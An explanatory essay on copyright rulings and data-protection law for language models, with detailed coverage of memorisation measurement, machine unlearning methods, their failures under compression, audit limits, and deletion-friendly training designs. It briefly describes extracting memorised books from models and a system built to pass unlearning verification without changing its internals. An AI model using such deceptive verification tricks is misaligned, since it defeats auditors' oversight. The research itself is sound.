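### How far the two rulings conflict

GEMA could sue over reproduction itself, under a very broad definition, while Getty had to show that the model was an infringing copy someone had brought into the country. Both courts still ended up asking whether the works were in the weights, so the difference between the claims matters less than it might seem. If the English judge had found photographs in the weights, Getty's claim would have been much stronger.

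The evidence explains more of the difference. GEMA had nine texts that both sides agreed OpenAI had trained on, and outputs that matched them. Getty had dropped its claim about outputs and was arguing that a model can infringe without storing anything. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, stresses that the court made its finding about the weights "on the evidence". The Getty judgment therefore gives little indication of how an English court would treat a model that reproduces an entire work.

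Some of the difference may come from the technology. Lyrics are short and appear in identical words on many websites, so anyone can check an output for an exact match. An image generator's output usually resembles many pictures at once. But the kind of model can't explain all of the difference, since the Munich court found memorised works in a music generator too.

Courts still disagree about what it means for a model to store a work. The English judge described the weights as purely the product of learned "patterns and features", as if that ruled out a copy. The Munich court considered a pattern specific enough to reproduce the lyrics to be a copy. Its view is easier to defend when a model outputs a long text from its training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) quote a remark from earlier work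 that such a text must be in the model's parameters because there is "nowhere else it could be".

The EU's highest court could settle part of this in a pending case, in which Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google over news articles used by the Gemini chatbot. But Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges on 3 November not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini's models on the publisher's articles. He still gave his views on training, some of them provisional, and considers that it involves reproduction. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar thinks the mining exception usually covers training if the developer had lawful access and the owner had not opted out. That view is more favourable to developers than the Munich ruling. The judges often follow such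 opinions but don't have to, and they have set no date for a judgment.

### Measuring what a model has memorised

The courts had to decide about particular works, and average rates of memorisation are of little use for that. Cooper and colleagues therefore measured individual books. Their measure is the probability that a model, given the preceding text, continues with exactly the next 50 tokens of the book:

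P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives the first of these tokens, p₂ is the probability that it gives the second after the first, and so on. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the probability of reproducing the passage is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, which is roughly three in five attempts. At 0.9 per token, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, which is about one in 200 attempts. At 0.5, it is less than one in a quadrillion.

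The probability falls so steeply because all 50 tokens have to be right, so a high value is strong evidence of memorisation. A model that has only learned how English novels usually go will often give the correct next word a low probability, and a few such words can bring the product close to zero. Standard legal phrases or a counting rhyme might be exceptions, since a model could predict them well from general patterns.

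Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of generating it, or one in 1,000 attempts. An average token probability of about 87 per cent is enough to reach that threshold. One passage from *The Great Gatsby* had a probability of about 35 per cent in one of Meta's Llama 1 models. The threshold is a scientific convention, and the researchers note that a court may want a different one. If it takes thousands of attempts to obtain a passage once, the practical risk is small, but a copy inside the model may matter to copyright law even if nobody can extract it.

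Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from Meta, had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel almost completely, and the researchers recovered a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* novel. Because memorisation varies by book and model, neither side in the copyright disputes can rely on a general statement about language models. The researchers expect this variation to complicate lawsuits brought for all authors at once.

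Open models lack the filters and additional training that companies use to try to prevent such outputs. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025 and recovered thousands of words of the same *Harry Potter* novel, nearly word for word, from each. The longest continuous passage was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1. For *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, Grok 3 produced about 3,700 words, or 1.3 per cent.

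These figures are minimums, because a different test might recover more text. They also don't show how newer models behave. A low figure for a commercial model is particularly hard to interpret, since the text may be absent from the weights or the company may only be blocking the model from outputting it.

### The matching dispute over personal data

Data protection authorities had argued about the same question a year before the two rulings. In July 2024 the Hamburg authority published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which argued that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks every text into tokens, so even a name may be split into fragments, that no single fragment identifies anyone, and that the weights record only how the fragments relate to each other across the whole training set. The authority did not regard a person's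 details in an output as proof that the model had stored them, and it thought that attacks to extract training data might often take disproportionate effort.

On the Hamburg view, Marta can demand access to or erasure of her personal data in the training dataset and in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but she has no such rights over the model itself. The housing office would benefit, because it could lawfully use a model even if the developer had broken data protection law in training it.

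The argument from tokens is too broad, because it would also mean that text files can't contain personal data. The characters in a text file identify nobody by themselves, but the file can still contain personal data because a program can put them back in order. The lyrics in the Munich case were also divided into tokens, and ChatGPT reproduced them. The argument from effort is better, since EU law considers how hard it would be to identify a person. But the effort varies with the text and the model, so this argument can't support a rule for all language models.

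The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in *Opinion 28/2024*, issued in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's authority. The Board says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must examine each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant: that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and that a user could obtain such data through questions, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

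To support its claim, a developer can show which sources it left out and which personal details it removed before training. It can also show that it used differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can change the model. The Board also wants to see tests against known attacks, and records of all this that an authority can check. If the evidence doesn't support the claim, the GDPR applies to the model itself.

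The Board gives no number for "insignificant", and it would be a mistake to use the 0.1 per cent figure from the research on books. Millions of people may ask a chatbot about Harry Potter, so a text that appears once in 1,000 attempts would still appear often. Perhaps ten people will ever ask about Marta, but one of them may be a landlord, and the Board's test also covers a determined person who tries many times. The test applies to every individual in the training data, so a developer can't pass it by reporting a low average.

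If a developer has broken the law, the Board says authorities can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, they may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, depending on the facts and on whether the order is proportionate. Authorities have so far handled individual requests much more mildly.

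Under the opinion, an organisation that uses another company's model, such as the housing office, should make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it lawfully, for instance whether an authority or court has found a violation. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and earlier violations in training don't make that operation unlawful. The office still has to follow the GDPR when it feeds applications into the model.

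### A person mentioned once or twice

The research on books doesn't establish whether a model has memorised a short newspaper story about a private person. Models generally memorise a text more readily when it occurs many times in training. A large collection of web text contains many copies and excerpts of *Harry Potter*, one of the most quoted novels in the world. A story that a local newspaper published once is probably more like the many books that most models had not memorised.

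But the evidence only supports "probably". Cooper and colleagues write that researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some texts. The training data may also contain the story more than once, or a court notice with the same names and address, and either could make memorisation more likely.

Word-for-word measurements also miss most of what matters in data protection. The GDPR covers any information that relates to Marta, however the model phrases it, whereas copyright protects only the wording of the story. Suppose the model gives each of 50 tokens in the story a probability of 0.7. It would reproduce the passage about once in 56 million attempts, so a test for memorised text would find nothing. But the information that could hurt her is in two or three of those tokens. If a user asks why Marta lost her flat and the model answers "rent arrears" in 40 per cent of its replies,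 it reveals that information whether or not it reproduces the rest of the passage.

That answer would not prove that the model has retained her story, because arrears are a common reason for evictions. A tester could ask the same question about invented people in the same city. If the model gives the same answer for 38 per cent of them, its answer about her most likely comes from general patterns, and there may be no record of her in the weights to erase. If it did so for only 3 per cent, retained information about her would be a much better explanation.

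Marta can't easily produce such evidence on her own. GEMA had an undisputed training set and songs that anyone could look up. Like Company couldn't show that Google had trained on its articles at all, and a private person is in a weaker position than a publisher. She could ask a chatbot about herself, but a blank answer may only mean that a filter is working. The developer has the training data and can read the token probabilities directly. It therefore helps her that the Board asks developers to document why their models should count as anonymous, and that a data protection authority can demand those records on her behalf.

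## Removing data after training

Suppose the data protection authority finds from the company's records that the model does hold the eviction story. The company then has to remove the story from a finished model. Because retraining is so expensive, researchers have looked for ways to adjust the existing weights. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes the goal as a model that at least "behaves like" one retrained on the same data minus the unwanted part. This approach, called approximate unlearning, provides no proof that the data is gone.

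### Forgetting Harry Potter

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to remove data from a trained model. The two Microsoft researchers tried to remove the *Harry Potter* books from Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, by fine-tuning it. This took one or two hours of graphics-processor time, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the more than 184,000 hours used for the original training.

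They first considered penalising the model whenever it correctly predicted the next word in the books. But most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mainly damages the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". And if the model learns not to name Ron as Harry's best friend, it names Hermione instead.

The researchers therefore estimated what a model that had never seen the books would have predicted at each point, and trained Llama to predict that. To find these neutral predictions, they trained a copy of the model even further on the books. Tokens whose scores rose in the copy were probably specific to the books, so the researchers marked them down:

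v_neutral = v_original − α × max(0, v_copy − v_original)

Here v is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and α was 5. In an invented example, "Ron" scores 10 in the original and 12 in the copy, while "her" scores 6 in both. The new score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, so "her" becomes the word the model should learn to predict.

This didn't work well enough by itself. The researchers also used GPT-4 to list about 1,500 expressions from the books with a neutral substitute for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They put the substitutes into the text, recorded what the original model predicted for the altered text, and used those predictions as training targets for the original wording.

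After 120 steps of fine-tuning, the probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22 per cent to zero. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The model's scores on seven standard tests of general ability fell by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points.

Some traces remained. The model still listed "Hogwarts" when the researchers asked for famous fictional schools. They considered such remnants no more than anyone could learn from Wikipedia, and published the model so that others could search for more. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, found more almost at once, while only checking that his software worked. In ten queries, the model named Harry Potter twice and came close two more times, once with a villain called "Voldemar Grunther". It also attributed "muggle" to the Harry Potter series, but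 named Terry Pratchett as the author. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) also reports that facts from the books still appeared in later tests.

The altered model also produced false statements. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports output stating that J. K. Rowling did not write the books and that no such series exists. In one of Eldan and Russinovich's own examples, the output describes Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. Such errors are harmless when they concern a fictional wizard, but if the company used the same method on Marta's story, the model might replace a true statement about her eviction with a false one about something else.

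Her story would also be harder to target, because a newspaper report about an eviction consists almost entirely of ordinary words. Eldan and Russinovich suspect that the books' many unusual names helped their method, and they expect difficulties with non-fiction.

### How the main methods work

Most methods start from a *forget set*, the texts the model should lose, and many also use a *retain set* of texts it should still handle well. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It moves the weights in the direction that raises the error on the forget set:

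θ ← θ + η∇L(forget set, θ)

Training a model to increase its error on the text being removed damages its ordinary language. It also has no natural stopping point, because the error grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that each update changes the weights about as much after the model has lost a text as before. The weights keep moving away from their original values, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject. To limit the damage, developers often add the error on the retain set to the objective.

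Zhang and colleagues proposed a version that slows itself down. It minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log[1 + (p_new / p_old)^β]

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the adjusted and the original model give to a text in the forget set. The strength of the push, relative to gradient ascent, is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = p_new / p_old. At the start r is 1, and so is the strength. With β = 1, the strength drops to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less likely than before, so the method largely leaves that text alone. The experiments in MUSE, a test of unlearning methods, used β = 0.1, which keeps the push strong for much longer.

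Negative preference optimisation delays the collapse but still harms related knowledge, because it lowers the probability of whole passages, including their ordinary words. It is also hard to know when to stop. Georgiev, Park and colleagues point out that a developer normally doesn't know what error a retrained model would have on each text. Different texts reach that level at different times, so whenever the developer stops, the model has forgotten some too little and others too much.

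Another method works on the model's internal activity rather than on its predictions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it as representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, as a way to reduce hazardous knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives its objective as

L_RMU = average of ‖h_new(forget) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h_new(retain) − h_old(retain)‖²

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a text at a chosen layer of the model, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push h in that direction. The first part makes the model's representation of the unwanted texts meaningless, and the second keeps its representation of the other texts close to the original. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU can lower a model's score on questions about dangerous biology without greatly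 lowering its general knowledge score.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing a layer without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge, since different kinds of knowledge share parts of the representation. A model probably represents an eviction story partly with features it also uses for tenancy law. If a company scrambled those features to remove Marta's story, the model might become worse at explaining notice periods to tenants, and a retain set without any tenancy law would not prevent this.

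### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as though it had never seen the data, so the obvious test is to train a model without that data and compare the two. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made this test practical by using invented people. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and fine-tuned two small models on all of them. They then used several unlearning methods to try to remove two, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they fine-tuned fresh copies of the models on only the remaining authors.

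For every question about a deleted author, they calculated

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the right answer

Carmen Montenegro, an invented author, writes historical fiction. A model that has learned this might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answers an average of 0.06, for a wrong-to-right ratio of 0.1. A model that has never seen her name has no basis for favoring the right answer, so its ratio might be about 1. (All values here are illustrative.) If an unlearned model gives the right answer 0.01 and the wrong ones an average of 0.2, its ratio is 20. It gives the right answer a much lower probability, relative to the wrong ones, than a model that had never seen her name would, which reveals that it once learned the answer.

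A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the comparison model. A p-value below 0.05 means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the original experiments, none of the four methods produced a p-value of 0.05 or higher when removing two authors. Some did with larger forget sets, but those models had become unusable. For example, one model's answer about an author's career was that she had a successful series behind her, "running running running".

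When one method removed data about 10 invented authors, the model's answers about the other invented authors got much worse, its answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and its knowledge of the world hardly changed. By analogy, if Marta's story were removed, the people most at risk of wrong answers would be those in similar stories.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's de facto testbed. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a wider test from real texts, the *Harry Potter* books and BBC news articles, and set six criteria. People who want their data removed expect the model not to reproduce the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. The company expects the model to stay useful and to cope with large deletions and many requests in a row.

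For the third criterion, the researchers used a membership test, which looks at how well a model predicts a text in order to guess whether it was trained on it. They report how far the result deviates from that of a retrained model. A large negative number means the model still treats the text as familiar, and a large positive one means it finds the text stranger than articles it has never seen. These are some of their results for the news articles:

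| Model | Reproduces the text | Answers questions about it | Membership (ideal: 0) | Answers questions about kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation, plus training on kept articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
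| Negative preference optimisation, held close to the original model | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

The retrained model scores above zero in the first two columns because the scores count words shared with the correct text, and a model can guess some of them. Gradient ascent scores lower in both columns but leaves a model that can't answer anything. The version in the fourth row almost never reproduces the articles, so a company that tested only for copied text would report success. But this model still answers questions about the articles far better than the retrained one, and the membership test easily identifies which articles were deleted. The model in the last row remains fairly useful but has forgotten much less than it should.

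The model also did worse on the articles it was supposed to retain when the researchers enlarged the forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and when they made four deletions in a row. The company behind a popular chatbot might receive thousands of deletion requests.

TOFU and MUSE also test an easier task than removing Marta's story. In both, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the texts shortly before removing them and knew exactly which texts to remove. Her story entered the model during its original training, possibly in several versions.

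### Forgotten material that returns

Even a model that passes these tests may still contain the data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compressed models after unlearning. They stored each weight with less precision, as companies often do to run models on cheaper hardware. Before compression, models treated with unlearning methods that also try to keep the model useful retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they should have lost. After compression to four bits per weight, they retained 83 per cent. In one case using the *Harry Potter* books, the figure rose from 13 to about 89 per cent.

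Compression can undo unlearning because these unlearning methods change the model's weights only slightly, to avoid damaging it, and rounding can erase slight changes. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.234 to 0.229 and compression then rounds to one decimal place, both values become 0.2. The compressed model is therefore nearly the same as if nobody had removed anything. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by making larger changes, concentrated in the parts of the model most involved with the unwanted data. But this approach was very sensitive to its settings, and the larger changes risked harming the model's other abilities.

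Further training can have a similar effect. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which a model regained hazardous knowledge after training on harmless, unrelated material. Suppliers routinely compress models and train them further when preparing them for customers, so removed data can return without anyone intending it. If the housing office's supplier relies on a developer's assurance that Marta's story is gone, it should find out whether the developer tested the version the office will use. It would also need new tests after every update.

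### Removing data and preventing outputs

An unlearning method without these weaknesses would still not satisfy everyone who asks for erasure. Bogen and colleagues argue that unlearning research confuses removing data from a model with preventing certain outputs, and that achieving one doesn't achieve the other.

Suppressing a model's outputs leaves the data in its weights, and even retraining from scratch without the data doesn't rule out similar content. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These included people's own photographs, some of which showed Mickey Mouse, and the model can produce images that closely resemble him. Similarly, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like could produce a particular number even if its developer had removed every document containing that number from the training data.

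Deciding what belongs in the forget set is also hard. A narrow set leaves relevant material behind, while a broad one removes things that nobody objected to. A developer who wants to be sure of removing Spiderman might have to remove comic books, spiders and much else. Bogen and colleagues conclude that no one can build a general-purpose model that does "everything but X". They also doubt that the technology will improve much soon, and want courts and regulators to ask whether a company made reasonable efforts.

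One reply is that the law sometimes requires only one of the two goals. In a 2019 case about Google, the EU's highest court required the company to hide certain links from people searching a name in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. Such suppression would address Marta's worry about future landlords. If her complaint is that the company used her data without permission, removing it may be enough, even though the model can still make guesses about her. Bogen and colleagues make both points, so the reply limits their argument more than it refutes it.

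Maini and colleagues offer a more optimistic reply. They consider famous people and characters the wrong test, because almost everyone who asks for erasure will appear in only a few documents. Removing a few documents should disturb a model much less than removing Harry Potter. That is plausible, and small deletions did cause less harm in their experiments. But even after small deletions, a statistical test could distinguish the unlearned models from the comparison model.

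Later methods have done better on these benchmarks. Negative preference optimisation achieved reasonable results on TOFU when removing half of the authors, while earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a p-value of 0.99 for removing two authors, close to the maximum of 1. This is a big improvement, but two authors provide only 40 questions, and such a small test can miss real differences. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) presented a method that beat RMU on two small models. With the new method, the models answered fewer hazardous questions correctly and did slightly better on general knowledge than with RMU.

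Those scores all come from what the models output. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) examined the models' internals and found that methods that appear effective may leave the supposedly forgotten data there. It calls current audits "superficial". *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), another November paper, compared unlearned models with exactly retrained ones. Only one of its two original combinations of model and dataset could support a verdict on the methods, and in that one, none of the tested versions of three methods passed all the checks. So Bogen and colleagues' forecast has held up reasonably well so far, although benchmark scores have risen.

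### Texts that resemble the deleted one

The eviction story may also exist in versions that the company didn't find. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied training sets that contain items similar to the deleted one. They paraphrased questions and answers several times, trained a language model on all the versions and then tried to remove the originals. Most methods left much of the content in place because the model had also learned it from the paraphrases. The paraphrases could even prevent the model from losing the originals. The same problem appeared in image models after full retraining.

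Xu and colleagues regard this as a failure of unlearning, which is defined as removing a sample's influence. That is debatable, because a model retrained without a text can't have learned anything from it, and whatever the model knows comes from the other texts. The experiment instead shows that a company can delete one document completely and still not give the person what she asked for. If a second newspaper rewrote the report about Marta, that version also contains her data, and the company should have looked for it. Xu and colleagues got consistently better results by adding techniques that make training more robust to small variations.

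But some similar texts should stay. An article about another family's eviction may use nearly the same words, and the company has no reason to remove it. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) looks for weights that matter for the unwanted texts but not for similar texts worth keeping. It measures similarity by how close two texts are in the model's internal representation. This closeness can't show whether two articles are about the same Marta, so someone still has to decide which ones to keep.

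### Why outsiders cannot certify a deletion

Suppose the company tells Marta that it has removed her story. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes three parties involved in checking such a claim: the person who made the request, the company that changed the model, and an auditor. Marta can only ask the model questions, and a blank answer may only mean that the company has suppressed the story rather than removed it.

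An expert who relies on outputs has the same problem, because the company controls those outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built a system whose answers satisfied verification methods about 97 per cent of the time, even though its internal state had not changed. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) goes further and concludes that the outputs of a model trained in the usual way, by gradient descent, can't show that data is gone. It did not test language models, but they are also trained by gradient descent.

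Zhou and colleagues propose a test for auditors who have access to the model's weights. The auditor compares the model's internal representations of the disputed data before and after the claimed removal and, as a control, does the same for data that should have stayed. If the relevant representations have not changed, the company's claim is probably false. A clear change is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the auditor also needs to know how a model trained without the data would represent it.

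That reintroduces the cost of retraining. *Deletion You Can Check* uses retrained models as its reference, which is practical when a company has fine-tuned a model on a known dataset. Validating the audit takes only a representative set of retrained models, not a new one for every request. But the paper limits its method to such cases, which excludes the unknown text used in original training. A company that retrained a large model from scratch for an audit could simply replace the old model with the new one.

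There are also theoretical limits. Maini and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Thudi and others showing that in some situations an audit is impossible even with a full record of how the weights changed during training. Gunn proved that no method applied to a finished model can be guaranteed to work regardless of how the model was trained, unless it does no better than retraining. Any useful proof must therefore depend on the original training procedure, which an outsider usually doesn't know. At present, an auditor of an ordinary language model can certify only that the company applied a certain method and that certain tests found no trace of the data.

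### How a deletion can expose the person who asked

Comparing two versions of a model can also harm the person the deletion was meant to protect. Suppose the old version gives "rent arrears" as the reason for Marta's eviction in 40 per cent of its replies and the new version in 3 per cent, while answers about other people in the city stay the same. Anyone with access to both versions could infer that she had asked for a deletion and what it concerned. If the developer published the old weights, copies will remain on other people's computers.

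Even a perfect deletion doesn't solve this. *Forgetting by Rewriting* describes a method that removes data exactly from certain kinds of model, but acknowledges that it doesn't stop an attacker who compares the model before and after. A clumsy deletion can be worse, because it may leave signs that an attacker can detect without the old version. In MUSE, several methods overcorrected, so the models predicted the deleted articles less well than articles they had never been trained on. A chatbot that talks freely about everyone in the eviction story except Marta would similarly draw attention to her.

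The company can reduce the risk by handling many deletion requests together and releasing the updated model along with other changes, so that a changed answer about one person reveals less. But an auditor needs to compare the old and new models, which is what exposes Marta. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) treats this as part of a dilemma in which a method has to forget the data, preserve what else the model has learned, resist leaks and still allow an audit. The company would also have to keep the old model, with Marta's data in it, until the audit was over. It would be safest to let only the data protection authority make the comparison and to require the company to delete the old model afterwards.

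## Building models so that data can be removed

All of these methods start from a finished model whose developer did not plan for deletion. A developer who expects deletion requests can prepare for them before training by confining each text's influence to one part of the model, limiting that influence, or keeping personal records out of the weights.

### Training in separate parts

Retraining is expensive because every text affects the whole model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues limited each text's effect by dividing the training data at random into shards and training a separate model on each. The models exchange no information during training and vote on each answer. When someone asks to have a record deleted, the company removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. This is exact unlearning, because the record never influenced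 the other models.

The method is called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Slicing also saves time within a shard. The company trains on the shard's data by adding one slice at a time, and saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. If the record is in slice 40 of 50, retraining can start from the copy saved before slice 40. On average this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast, because the later steps also train on all the earlier slices and so take the longest.

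With 20 shards, one request costs about a twentieth of a full retraining. If the company handles K random requests together, the expected number of shards it has to retrain is

20 × [1 − (1 − 1/20)^K]

where (1 − 1/20)^K is the probability that all K requests miss a given shard. For 20 requests this probability is about 0.36, so the company has to retrain about 13 of the 20 models. For 60 requests it is about 0.05, and the company has to retrain 19. Handling 20 requests one by one would be worse, since 20 retrainings of a twentieth each add up to a full one. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding no longer saves time once there are more than about three requests per shard.

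They also cite evidence that people ask to have roughly one data point in a million deleted. For a collection of 3.2 billion documents, like OLMo's, that would be about 3,200 requests. The company would need more than 1,000 shards to benefit, and each model would then learn from less than a thousandth of the data.

Models trained on smaller shards are weaker. With 20 shards and 50 slices, retraining was 4.63 times as fast on a simple task with shopping data and 2.45 times as fast on recognising house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs for which the right category was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Writing text is probably more like the ImageNet task, and a chatbot built this way would have to run 20 models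 for every token. In a test with ten shards, Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy to less than one point by starting from a model already trained on public data. But the company could then delete only the data it added later, not Marta's eviction story, which would be in the public data.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee also requires people's deletion requests not to depend on the models the company has released. Marta might ask for deletion because a chatbot repeated her story, and after many such requests, the remaining data would partly reflect what the old model had revealed. Choosing the shards independently of one another makes guarantees possible for such requests too.

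### A module for each data owner

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, applied a similar idea to language models at the Allen Institute for AI. They began with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy and trains an extra module on its own data, for 50 billion tokens, while the public part stays fixed. Because every module is trained to work with the same public part, the modules work reasonably well with each other. The combined model has eight modules, including the public model's own, and a component called a router picks the four most suitable for each token. If an owner withdraws, the operator removes its module and router entry without retraining.

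The researchers simulated seven data owners with collections such as news, academic papers and Reddit posts. The combined model has 37 billion weights and scored an average of 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller test, a combined model with three added modules scored 47.8. A comparable model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much, so separate training sacrifices fairly little performance. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks.

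However, each module belongs to an organisation, not a person. If a publisher had contributed the eviction story in a news module, the operator could remove Marta's data immediately only by removing the whole module. The publisher could instead retrain the module without the story, which takes a twentieth as many tokens as training the public model did. If the story was in the public web text, removing or retraining a module would not remove it.

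The guarantee also requires that the withdrawn data did not influence the shared parts. Shi and colleagues describe an optional last step that adjusts the router on public texts resembling each owner's data. A classifier trained on the owner's data selects those texts, so a faint trace could remain in the router unless the developer repeats this step after a withdrawal. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a clearer case, a design that averages the layers its modules share. Removing a module but keeping the old average does not give perfect unlearning.

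### Replaying the training run

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, keeps the model whole and makes its training repeatable. For every small batch, the program logs its texts, the random seed and the learning rate. It also saves the model's state at intervals. To delete a text, the developer returns to the last state saved before the text first appeared and repeats the training from there, leaving the text's entry empty. In one test, X deleted a random 5 per cent of the records from a training run on a model with 2.8 billion weights. All the resulting weights were identical to those from a separate run without those records.

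Replay reproduces the original run with gaps where the deleted texts were. Ordinary retraining also leaves those texts out, but it would repack the remaining texts into new batches and end with different weights. An auditor can repeat the replay and compare every number, which is impossible with the approximate methods. Replay does not guard against a company that falsifies both the log and the checksums meant to protect it.

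Replay saves little time when the texts to be removed are scattered through the training run. If m randomly placed texts must be removed, the developer must on average repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training, even with a saved state exactly where it is needed. This is half the training for one text and 95 per cent for 20. In the test with 2.8 billion weights, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183. X tested only additional training of existing models on a single graphics processor. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, and nobody has shown that the method stays exact at that scale. The method also doesn't help with a model whose developer kept no such log.

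### Limiting influence in advance

Differential privacy takes effect during training, before anyone has asked for anything. A training procedure M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The procedure is random, so the same dataset could produce many different models. The definition limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

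Suppose S contains every model that would reveal to a landlord that Marta had rent arrears, and that training without her story has a 1 per cent chance of producing such a model. With ε = 2, including her story can raise that chance to at most e² × 1 per cent, or about 7.4 per cent. A 10 per cent chance could rise to about 74 per cent. Similarly, someone who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that her story was in the training data could become at most 88 per cent sure by studying the model. These are worst cases, and one text usually has a much smaller effect.

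To achieve this, the training program calculates separately how each text would change the weights, and scales down any change larger than a limit C. It then adds random noise:

g = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Here gᵢ is the gradient for text i and B is the number of texts in the batch. The noise mostly hides a detail from a single text but not a pattern that thousands of texts share, so large batches are essential. Google used about 518,000 sequences per step to train VaultGemma. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the largest open language model trained from the start with such a guarantee. The model has a billion weights, and the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

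The protection makes the model considerably worse, as these scores show:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, no differential privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

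Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in the announcement *VaultGemma* that the model is as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. It is far less useful than the models that offices use today.

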